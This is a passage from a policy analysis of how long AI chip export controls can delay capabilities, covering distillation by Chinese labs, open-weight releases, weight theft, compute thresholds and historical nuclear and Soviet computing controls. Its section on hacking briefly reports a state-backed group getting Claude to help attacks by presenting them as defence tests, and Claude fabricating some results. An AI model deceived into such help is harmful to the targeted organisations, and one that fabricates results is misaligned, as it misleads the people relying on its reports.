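Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to affect its next model, though he accepts that the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model. His main argument is that the best models now gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts and another model's answers can't replace them. In his later post, Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came too late to help train Kimi K3.

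The Zyphra researcher agrees, and points out that DeepSeek's original R1 paper showed a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions to start from. The result was less efficient and somewhat odd, but it worked. China also has plenty of experts who could write training data if labs lost access to American models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts that a cut-off would be a temporary setback, and that it would most hurt independent labs that lack the large technology companies' own data.

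CNAS replies that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to put this much effort into distillation if it did not benefit them. It also notes that China has a less developed industry for expert-written data, which suggests that Chinese labs get such data from American models. But distillation can be worth the effort because it is cheaper than hiring experts, even if it shortens the lag only slightly.

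Direct evidence is unlikely to show soon how much distillation helps Chinese developers. Researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that researchers have neither the data nor the original model, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing test results doesn't help much. Chinese models do better on science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that they copied those skills or that their developers concentrated on useful ones.

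Spending on experiments is an indirect test of copying, since a lab that copies should need fewer experiments and have more compute left for final training runs. Epoch AI compared companies' spending and found that MiniMax devoted a larger share to final runs, but Z.AI did not.

### What the safeguards have cost Chinese labs

American companies have made distillation harder since the February accusations. Anthropic looks for patterns of use that suggest data collection, checks some groups of customers more strictly and shares what it finds with other companies. Chhabra said in July that the company was closing on the order of millions of accounts a week. A House committee approved a bill that would list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

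The delay of Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is the clearest sign that such measures slow development. One of the unnamed people quoted in The Business Times said the model missed its November 2026 release date partly because the safeguards had become more effective. Z.AI had hoped to finish the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of the year, one or two months late, but the new limits on rented chips then threatened a longer delay.

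At g = 6 and h = 2, losing all of a threefold saving would delay a lab by about five months. Z.AI's delay before the chip rule was shorter, as expected if safeguards remove only part of the saving. But this is one model from one company, and safeguards were only one reason for its delay. Z.AI also had another model to offer customers, the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4, which it released on 23 November and says performs as well as models three or four times as large.

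If only a few companies make their models hard to distill, labs can distill other companies' models instead. According to Constantin, Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta because those from OpenAI and Anthropic became harder to copy. Chinese labs can also learn from each other's open-weight models, so once one lab has an ability, better protection in the United States does little to stop that ability from spreading to the rest. Lambert suspects that open-weight models may even be easier to learn from.

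### When a developer publishes the weights

An open-weight release changes the calculation more than distillation does. Let t₀ be the date when the denied state would train a model with the capability without controls, t₁ the date when it would do so with them, and P the date when someone publishes a comparable model. Under controls, the state acquires the capability at t₁ or P, whichever comes first. If P falls between t₀ and t₁,

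delay = P − t₀

and how many chips the state has for training no longer matters. If P comes before t₀, the controls cause no delay at all.

Suppose an American lab reaches a capability in January 2027. Without controls, a Chinese lab would train an equally capable model by April 2027. Controls would delay that until April 2029. At g = 10 and h = 2, a two-year delay requires R = 400, which means denying China 99.75% of the compute it would otherwise have. If a developer outside China publishes a comparable model in May 2027, China can download it that day, so the controls cause a delay of one month instead of 24.

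The four months between the American breakthrough and the release in this example are typical. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the ECI, according to Epoch AI.

However, most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese labs. When a Chinese lab such as Moonshot publishes a model, China already has the capability, so the release can't shorten China's delay. American open-weight models have so far been too weak to shorten it either. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but a Qwen model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier scores five points higher on the ECI. Open-weight releases have therefore probably removed little of the delay that chip controls impose on China as a whole, though they help the weaker Chinese labs.

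Chip controls on China can also delay other governments and private groups by postponing when a capability becomes freely available. If the first lab to publish it is Chinese and the controls make that lab three months late, everyone waiting for the release waits three months longer. This effect disappears if an American or European company publishes a comparable model first. Companies often change their minds about whether to publish their models' weights. Meta moved away from open-weight releases and then said it planned to publish versions of its next models "eventually", while Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed, according to Epoch AI.

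### How soon a capability reaches a home computer

Some open-weight models are small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card. Epoch AI found that an Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model released in July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

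Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The Qwen model fits this warning, since it matched o1 on the overall index but scored four points lower on GPQA Diamond and three lower on MMLU-Pro.

The gaming-card figure is based on models released up to August 2025. The four-month average for 2026 covers open-weight models of every size, and the largest do not fit on a gaming card. Even if each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 H100s. A company with a small data centre, or enough money to rent one, can therefore use the best open-weight model immediately, while someone with a gaming computer has to wait until a much smaller model is equally good.

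### Stolen weights

Theft has the same effect on the formula as publication, with P as the date of the theft. But a thief can take a model before its developer releases it, including one the developer considers too dangerous to release. Withholding a model prevents other labs from distilling it but does not protect it from theft. A stolen model, however, initially reaches only the thief rather than everyone.

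American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights from hackers and disloyal employees, according to CNAS. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). President Trump has since ordered the military and intelligence agencies to help protect frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

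### What a shortage of chips still limits

A state that has downloaded or stolen a model still needs chips to run it. Defenders of chip controls can therefore reply that the controls limit how widely the state uses a capability even when they haven't stopped the state from getting it. The number of copies a state can run is proportional to its compute, so with a tenth of the compute it can run a tenth as many copies.

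The delay formula can also estimate how long this limit lasts if g is now the factor by which better algorithms cut the compute needed to run a model of given ability each year. That factor is about 3. With R = 10 and h = 2, the state reaches any given scale of use 15 months later than it would have without controls. In the example above, China would get the model only one month late, but it would be 15 months late in reaching the point where it could run, say, 100,000 copies.

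The November 2026 rule lets Chinese companies rent some chips for this purpose. The 750 H100s available without a licence at a foreign site could hold at most about 40 copies of Kimi K3, although each copy can handle many requests at once. That might be enough for a team of hackers, but it is far too little to monitor a country's communications.

Limits on inference therefore matter most for harms that grow with the number of copies of a model running, such as mass surveillance or attacks on thousands of networks at once. They do little to prevent a single attack. The attacker may not even need to own chips because, as CNAS points out, American cloud companies offer open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

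## Which dangerous capabilities need too little compute to be denied?

Chip controls can delay a capability only if it takes more compute than people can get unnoticed. Forging a voice takes so little compute that no rule on AI chips could prevent it, while running a hundred thousand hacking agents takes a large data centre. Biological design and most hacking fall in between. For these, the effect of controls depends on whether they target a private group or a state, and it can change within a year or two.

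### The smallest amount a control can deny

The enforceable threshold is the smallest amount of compute that a control could deny without policing ordinary computers. It depends on how many chips an owner can have before the authorities take an interest. Someone with n chips can carry out

C = n × s × u × t

operations, where s is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, u is utilisation (the share of that speed the chips reach in practice) and t is the running time in seconds. If the authorities ignore groups of up to n chips, they cannot deny anyone a training run smaller than C.

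*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would limit compute, with caps on training runs that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest limits match those in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would regulate any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s.

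An H100 can carry out 989 trillion operations a second, so an unregistered cluster of 16 can carry out 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At 40% utilisation, the cluster carries out 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 2 × 10²³ in a year, which is the enforceable threshold under the draft treaty. The treaty would also monitor training runs above 10²² operations, but the cluster could finish a run of that size in 18 days.

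Actual export controls leave far more hardware available. The table applies the same calculation to a gaming card with about a fifth of an H100's speed, the roughly 760 H100s that a Chinese company can rent at one foreign site without needing a licence, and the foreign chips in China suitable for large training runs.

| Hardware beyond the control | Operations in three months | Operations in a year |
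|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 gaming card | 7 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²¹ |
| 16 H100s | 5 × 10²² | 2 × 10²³ |
| 760 H100s | 2 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 670,000 H100-equivalents | 2 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁷ |

The last line shows why a threshold that works against a private group may not work against China. If the Chinese government pooled these chips, it could carry out a run larger than three of the four proposals would allow. Three months of use would be enough for a run about twice as large as the fourth proposal's limit.

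Owners can also get around a limit on cluster size by combining clusters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites DeepMind research that cut the amount of data that chips must exchange during training by a factor of about a hundred, which makes it easier to train across separate sites. In a year, five unregistered clusters of 16 H100s each could together reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. The paper therefore recommends both limiting cluster size and tracking total compute use.

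A capability that starts above the enforceable threshold eventually falls below it as methods improve. If it takes F operations today and the threshold is E, this happens after

ln(F/E) / ln g

years. At g = 10, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today falls below 2 × 10²³ in 2.7 years. At g = 3, it takes 5.7 years.

### Forged voices and images

In 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a model that imitates a voice from a three-second recording. They trained it on 16 V100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Even a month of training on those chips would take only 2 × 10²¹ operations, which one RTX 5090 could perform in less than a year.

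Image generators take more compute, but still too little for chip controls to deny. Training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator from 2022, took 150,000 hours of A100 time, according to its developers. At 40% utilisation, that is about 7 × 10²² operations, or four months on 16 H100s. The finished model runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

Criminals and political operatives have used forgeries of both kinds. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of senior colleagues. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. Both cases came well after the October 2022 chip controls, which could not have prevented either.

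### Biological design models

Biological design models learn from protein or DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. Scientists use them to propose new proteins or stretches of DNA. The compute they need varies widely. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on 128 processor cores for about eleven days. The training took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations, which would take one gaming graphics card about a year.

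Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, is far larger, with 40 billion parameters, and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per letter. That is about eleven times what 16 H100s can do in a year, so a strict treaty could have stopped a private group from training it. But the Arc Institute published the parameters, so others can run the model without training it. At two bytes per parameter, the full model needs about 80 gigabytes of memory, or one to two H100s. A smaller version with 7 billion parameters fits on a gaming card.

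The evidence of what these models can do comes from research rather than attacks. In 2025 scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. The same year, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that design tools could hide harmful proteins from the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. The suppliers of that software have since improved it. Neither result shows that an untrained person could cause an outbreak, because a design is useless to someone who can't do the laboratory work. Evo 2's developers also excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data.

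A general-purpose language model could help with the laboratory work by answering questions and correcting mistakes. Anthropic added stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training. Anthropic has not published how much compute Opus 4 took. Language models this capable need far more compute than most biological design models, so chip controls can delay this kind of help for longer, at least until someone publishes a comparable model without effective safeguards.

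### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Hackers already use AI models that chip controls cannot take back. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which describes organisations in several sectors reporting attacks by AI agents. The agency has seen such attacks rise since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). It says the attacks are cheap largely because attackers can use freely available hacking software, which they combine with cheap open models or with access to closed models from illegal resellers.

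The agents work faster, cost less and search more thoroughly than human attackers, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The agents are also easy to detect, although the agency warns that later ones may be stealthier.

The agency did not say which models the attackers used, so their training compute is unknown. For comparison, training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At g = 10, the compute needed to train an equally capable model would fall below the draft treaty's enforceable threshold in about 15 months. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's parameters are already public, so this delay matters only for models whose parameters have not been published.

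Running the strongest open-weight models takes more hardware. Kimi K3 needs at least 18 H100s, so the draft treaty would regulate any cluster that could hold the whole model. But an attacker can pay for access by the request. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65 in the agency's tests of early 2026. The best model completed more than half of the attack, nearly six times as many steps as the best model from eighteen months earlier.

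An attacker can also use a closed model that runs on its developer's own chips. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group falsely presented the attacks to Claude as tests of defences, and used it for 80–90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude fabricated some results, so people had to check its work. Chip controls did not affect this campaign, because Claude ran on American-owned chips.

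Finding new flaws in well-defended software is harder than exploiting known ones, and so far the best closed models are much better at it than open-weight models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported on 1 December 2026 that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which contained no deliberately planted flaw. K3, by contrast, could not take full control of a browser even through known flaws. Controls can still delay this capability, but only while open-weight models lag behind.

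Defenders use the same ability. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). In early November, experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in the exploitation of flaws. But one of the agency's technology chiefs expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

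### The thresholds written into law

Governments have mostly used compute thresholds to decide which developers must give them information, not to deny anyone chips. The US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk" and places additional duties on its developer.

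The biological threshold is about half the compute 16 H100s can perform in a year, so a developer could exceed it with too little hardware for even the draft treaty to regulate. Evo 2 exceeded it about 22-fold, while AlphaFold 2 fell well below it. A small unregistered cluster could not come close to the other two thresholds.

Kaplan disclosed in December that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations, so the 2023 order's reporting rule would not cover them if it were still in force. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Covert projects could need fewer chips than the designers of such agreements assumed.

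Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" does not rule out the strongest models having used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods would reduce this to about 10²⁶. Even if that is right, Fable 5 would have been well below the limit of 10²⁷ in two of the proposed agreements.

A lower threshold would cover more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about 100 times below leading models and warned of costs for smaller developers. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens his first point, because most of the 2026 Claude models exceeded the cutoff by less than a factor of ten, if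 at all.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. This exempts small companies, but it would also miss a small group that trained a dangerous model with little compute. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for such models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

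*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Regulators would have to raise a compute threshold over time to keep the number of covered models manageable, as Epoch AI also notes, but they would have to lower it by a factor of g each year to keep covering one fixed capability. At g = 10, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to 10²³ within two years.

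A developer can also use reinforcement learning to improve a model that someone else has published. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the score on Anthropic's own capability index rose from 130 to 140 over three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same pretraining results. The draft treaty therefore prohibits further training of existing models above 10²³ operations, but 16 H100s could reach that limit in six months.

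These problems matter less if regulators use a threshold only to choose which models to examine more closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends this use, with tests of those models then determining what safeguards they need. A government that wants to delay a capability has no such second step, so its control fails if the capability takes less compute than the threshold.

### Harms that need many chips

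Some of the most serious dangers may need so much compute that controls can still deny it. Pilz and colleagues argue that the most severe risks are likely to come from the most capable models and their large-scale use, so overseeing the largest users of compute would address these risks for a time. For these harms, compute for inference can matter more than compute for training.

By a rough calculation, running 100,000 agents at once would take about 11,000 H100s. A model uses about two operations per active parameter (one it uses for that token) for each token it writes. Nesov guesses that one recent generation of Claude Opus has about 450 billion active parameters. An agent writing 50 tokens a second would then use 4.5 × 10¹³ operations a second, and an H100 at 40% utilisation could run about nine such agents. The true number of chips is probably higher, because agents also read large amounts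 of text and chips often run less efficiently when generating it.

A private group could not easily hide a cluster of 11,000 H100s, which is 15 times what a Chinese company can rent at one foreign site without a licence. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for inference to a third each year, the fleet would fit within the rental limit after two and a half years and on 16 H100s after six. The same control would be much weaker against China, because 11,000 H100s are less than 1% of the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents already in the country, including Chinese-made chips. Controls could still keep China from running millions of agents alongside its companies' other work.

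Each agent can also solve harder tasks when it has more compute, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which reports that tests with modest compute limits understate agents' hacking ability. An attacker with few chips may therefore get less out of the same model than a state would, but can still exploit organisations with ordinary weaknesses for the price of a cheap test run.

Automated AI research is the strongest case for denial, because a shortage of chips slows both the AIs doing the research and their experiments. If AI did all the research, a state with a fifth of its rival's compute would progress at about a fifth of the speed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks compute allocation as one of three measures of how fast AI is building its successors. But a state denied chips could still copy methods that its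 rival publishes or fails to protect.

### Which capabilities denial can delay

The table sorts the capabilities by whether chip controls can still delay them. It treats private groups and China separately because China already has enough chips to train models with most of these capabilities.

| Capability | Training compute | Hardware to use it | Delay for private groups | Delay for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
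| Voice and image forgery | 10²³ or less | One gaming card | None | None |
| Published biological design models | 3 × 10²¹ to 2 × 10²⁴ | One gaming card to two H100s | None | None |
| Attacks on known software weaknesses | Published models are enough | Rented access | None | None |
| Expert help with biological weapons | Unknown | Up to about 18 H100s | Until an open-weight model can give it | Months at most |
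| Finding new flaws in well-defended software | Probably near 10²⁶ | More chips give better results | Until an open-weight model can do it | Months |
| Running 100,000 capable agents | Published models may be enough | 11,000 H100s or more | Years | Little, except at much larger scale |
| Automated AI research | Frontier models | A large share of a leading lab's chips | Years | Longest, if methods stay secret |

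## How long did export controls delay nuclear weapons and Soviet computing?

Western governments tried to delay other states' technology with export controls long before AI. They restricted computer exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, and have restricted nuclear equipment exports since the 1970s. The targeted states fell years behind, but the controls' share of that delay is still disputed because they also suffered from bad management, sanctions, sabotage and war.

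### What the nuclear suppliers withheld

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp explain in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008). A state can enrich uranium, usually by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges to separate out the lighter isotope that a bomb needs. Or it can make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant.

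The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires exporters of nuclear supplies to place them under safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A group of exporters, later known as the Zangger Committee, drew up a "trigger list" of items that required safeguards. The list left out enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France, a major exporter, had not joined the group.

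In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian reactor and heavy water from the United States. Washington responded by organising the Nuclear Suppliers Group with Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union. In 1975 the group agreed on guidelines under which members would require safeguards on a longer "trigger list" of nuclear exports and show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology (National Security Archive, *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, 2014).

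The guidelines were voluntary, and an American official who helped to found the group acknowledged that they could not stop a state from developing the technology itself. The group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about what to do next. It met again only after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors discovered how advanced Iraq's nuclear program was, and then added controls on dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The controls therefore had many gaps for much of the period in which Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and Iran were trying to buy equipment.

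### Pakistan

Pakistan started its weapons programme in 1972 and hoped to get plutonium from a reprocessing plant that France was building at Chashma. France cancelled the contract in 1978, partly because of American pressure, and the unfinished building stood empty for decades.

By then Pakistan had another route. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had worked in the Dutch centrifuge programme and stolen its designs. Pakistani agents bought the parts from Western companies, often without breaking any rule, because the trigger list did not cover dual-use goods. One such part was the inverter, which controls the electricity supply to a centrifuge's motor. In November 1978 Britain banned the export of inverters and asked other suppliers to do the same, but a shipment had already gone through. The United States began its own campaign that month and sent about 300 diplomatic protests to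 supplier countries over the next three years, according to the National Security Archive (2011).

Neither the British nor the American government expected to stop Pakistan's nuclear programme. British officials recognised that Pakistan could make inverters itself and that delay might be the best outcome, as Nonproarchive's *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023) records. American officials hoped at least to slow the programme and raise its costs.

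*Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Koch, 2014) reports that in 1983 Pakistan produced highly enriched uranium and tested a device with no weapons-grade material in its core, and that by 1986 it could deliver a bomb by aircraft. The export-control campaign began in November 1978, so it cannot have delayed the uranium by more than about five years. The actual delay must have been shorter, because Pakistan needed some of that time to build its centrifuges and get them working. The cancellation of the French plant delayed plutonium for longer. Pakistan did not produce any for weapons until about 1998, but by then it had been making bombs from uranium for years.

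Foreign help also offset some of the effect of export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb design, help with enrichment and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. American pressure was also inconsistent. In 1982 US intelligence noticed a rise in Pakistan's secret purchases, but Pakistan was a key partner in the war against Soviet forces in Afghanistan and the Reagan administration did not want to jeopardise its aid, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

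### Iraq and Libya

In 1981, Israel bombed Osiraq, an unfinished reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Hymans (2012) argues in *Botching the Bomb* that the raid turned Saddam Hussein's vague intentions into a dedicated weapons project. No supplier would openly sell Iraq an enrichment plant, so its scientists revived a method of enriching uranium with magnets that the United States had used in the 1940s and later made public. They also worked on centrifuges, with help from German engineers and a 1960 design report that the programme's head got from an Italian contact.

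After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Hymans blames Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who took over the programme in the mid-1980s. In 1987, Kamel asked the scientist in charge how long the first centrifuge would take. The scientist thought it would take two years but said one, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first test run. War and inspections then ended the programme.

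Inspectors were shocked by how well equipped the secret Iraqi sites were. Hymans thinks a motivated, professional team could have built a bomb with that equipment in a couple of years. If so, export controls had failed to keep the equipment out, and something else was holding Iraq back.

Libya had even less success with what it bought. It sought a bomb for about three decades, and Western suppliers refused to help it take the more obvious routes. In the late 1990s it went to Khan, who by then ran a smuggling network that sold centrifuges and a weapon design. The network made some of the parts in Malaysia, which had no comprehensive export controls until 2010. But Libya couldn't get the equipment to work. It abandoned the project in 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States and the seizure of a shipload of centrifuge parts. Inspectors then found many of its purchases still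 in their packing crates.

### Iran

Iran's programme dates from the mid-1980s, and its first centrifuge designs also came from Khan's network. In the 1990s the United States persuaded Russia to cancel a planned sale of centrifuges, and China to abandon a project to supply a plant for converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Iran built the conversion plant anyway, using Chinese designs, and began running it about seven years after China withdrew.

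Hymans points out that Iran needed 25 years to start accumulating uranium enriched to 20%, which is well below weapons grade. Most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s predicted an Iranian bomb by 2000. Analysts then moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015.

Supply controls were only one of many obstacles to an Iranian bomb. Iran halted its organised work on weapon design in 2003. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and assassins killed several of the country's scientists. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, but it expanded enrichment again after the United States withdrew in 2018. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, but no known bomb. These obstacles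 account for some of those forty years, but Iran may also have chosen to stop just short of building a weapon.

### How much of the time did the controls gain?

Hymans counts seven countries that launched dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched projects after 1970, only three had succeeded by 2012, and those three took about 17 years on average. The fall in the success rate is unlikely to be due to chance. If ten successes were distributed at random among the 17 projects, all seven early projects would succeed less than 1% of the time. The ten-year increase in average duration is less certain, because the later average is based on only three projects.

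Export controls may explain the slowdown in nuclear weapons programmes, but Hymans objects that they became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after it began. He thinks the later programmes were slower because most belonged to states whose leaders bullied their scientists and promoted people for loyalty. Koch, who modelled governments' decisions to accelerate across all nuclear weapons programmes, also finds domestic causes. Governments were more likely to accelerate if they had independent nuclear agencies and less likely if they were more militarised.

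Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. He studied centrifuge development in 20 countries and found that 14 succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). Australia's team, for example, had three to six researchers in its first three years. By Kemp's estimate, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014 (passage reproduced in Milan, 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*).

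This shows that controls cannot make centrifuges unobtainable, but they could still delay a state. Several of the countries Kemp studied, such as Sweden and Italy, had strong engineering industries. An early American study by the Union Carbide Nuclear Company concluded that even Cuba could have centrifuges within eight years, but only with a larger nation's help. Kemp concedes, in MIT News' *3 Questions*, that Libya and possibly Iraq failed because of weaknesses in their own institutions, and that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. A badly run programme has more chances to go wrong if it has to smuggle its parts or make them itself. Controls and bad management may therefore have caused more delay together than either would have alone.

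Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that American sanctions have deterred states that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes, but have not halted programmes already under way. The evidence is data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s. Nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. Other scholars in a roundtable at ISSF, an academic forum on international security, found the argument convincing.

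If, as Miller finds, the threat of sanctions deterred the states with most to lose, the ones that went ahead were isolated regimes, which are also likely to be the worst run. American policy could then be part of the reason for the poor management that Hymans describes, even though sanctions did nothing to disrupt the programmes themselves.

The best evidence that supply matters comes from studies of foreign help. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Matthew Kroenig, using similar data from about 1950 to 2000, found that states receiving sensitive assistance, such as enrichment technology, were more likely to acquire a bomb. It is hard to tell whether the help caused these outcomes, since a government that already wants a bomb will look for help. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead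 to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) disputes the link with civilian programmes. It argues that states with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely to seek weapons, because the programmes attract monitoring and make those states more vulnerable to sanctions.

These cases are hard to convert into a number of years of delay. Hymans's ten extra years roughly measure everything that slowed the later programmes, so supply controls presumably account for only part of them. The campaign that began in 1978 delayed Pakistan, a determined state with a stolen design and Chinese help, by less than five years. Libya's lack of skills might have prevented a bomb even if every supplier had been willing to sell. Controls seem to have gained more time against states that were already struggling than against those most likely to succeed.

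### Computers for the Soviet bloc

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. Any member could veto an exception. CoCom limited computers by how fast they processed data, much as American rules now do for AI chips. In 1977, for example, the US government refused to let the American company Control Data sell a Cyber 76, one of the fastest machines of its time, to a Soviet weather centre.

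The Soviet Union responded in the late 1960s by deciding to copy IBM's System/360 as the basis for a family of computers, so that it could also use IBM's software. The dates of comparable machines give a rough idea of the Soviet lag.

| American machine | Year | Soviet counterpart | Year | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 | 1964 | ES-1020 | 1972 | 8 years |
| DEC VAX-11/780 | 1977 | SM-1700 | 1987 | 10 years |
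| IBM Personal Computer | 1981 | ES-1840 | 1986 | 5 years |

Estimates made at the time covered a similar range. In the early 1980s, American officials said that legal purchases and theft had cut the West's lead over the Soviet Union in microelectronics from about ten years to about five. Specialists often put the lead in the largest scientific computers at ten years or more.

These figures have several weaknesses. Some estimates dated a Soviet machine from its first prototype and others from mass production, which could be years later. A single number also left out how few machines Soviet factories made and how often they broke down. The officials who warned of a shrinking lead were often arguing for stricter controls, so they had a reason to stress how much the Soviets had gained from the West.

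A more basic problem is that all of them measure the whole Soviet lag, not the part that export controls caused. The lag did not rise and fall with the strictness of the controls. In the early 1950s, when CoCom's embargo was at its strictest, the Soviet BESM was probably the fastest computer in Europe. The Soviet Union fell further behind in the 1970s, when the West was selling it more. Central planning was a large part of the reason. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, so they had little incentive to interrupt work for a new design, and rival ministries built machines that could not run each other's programs. Copying added to the lag, because engineers could not start until the original was on the market.

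Controls probably hurt the Soviet Union where it needed Western machines in quantity or the equipment to make its own components. Small numbers of machines were easier to get. In 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of a VAX computer bound for the Soviet Union, but others got through.

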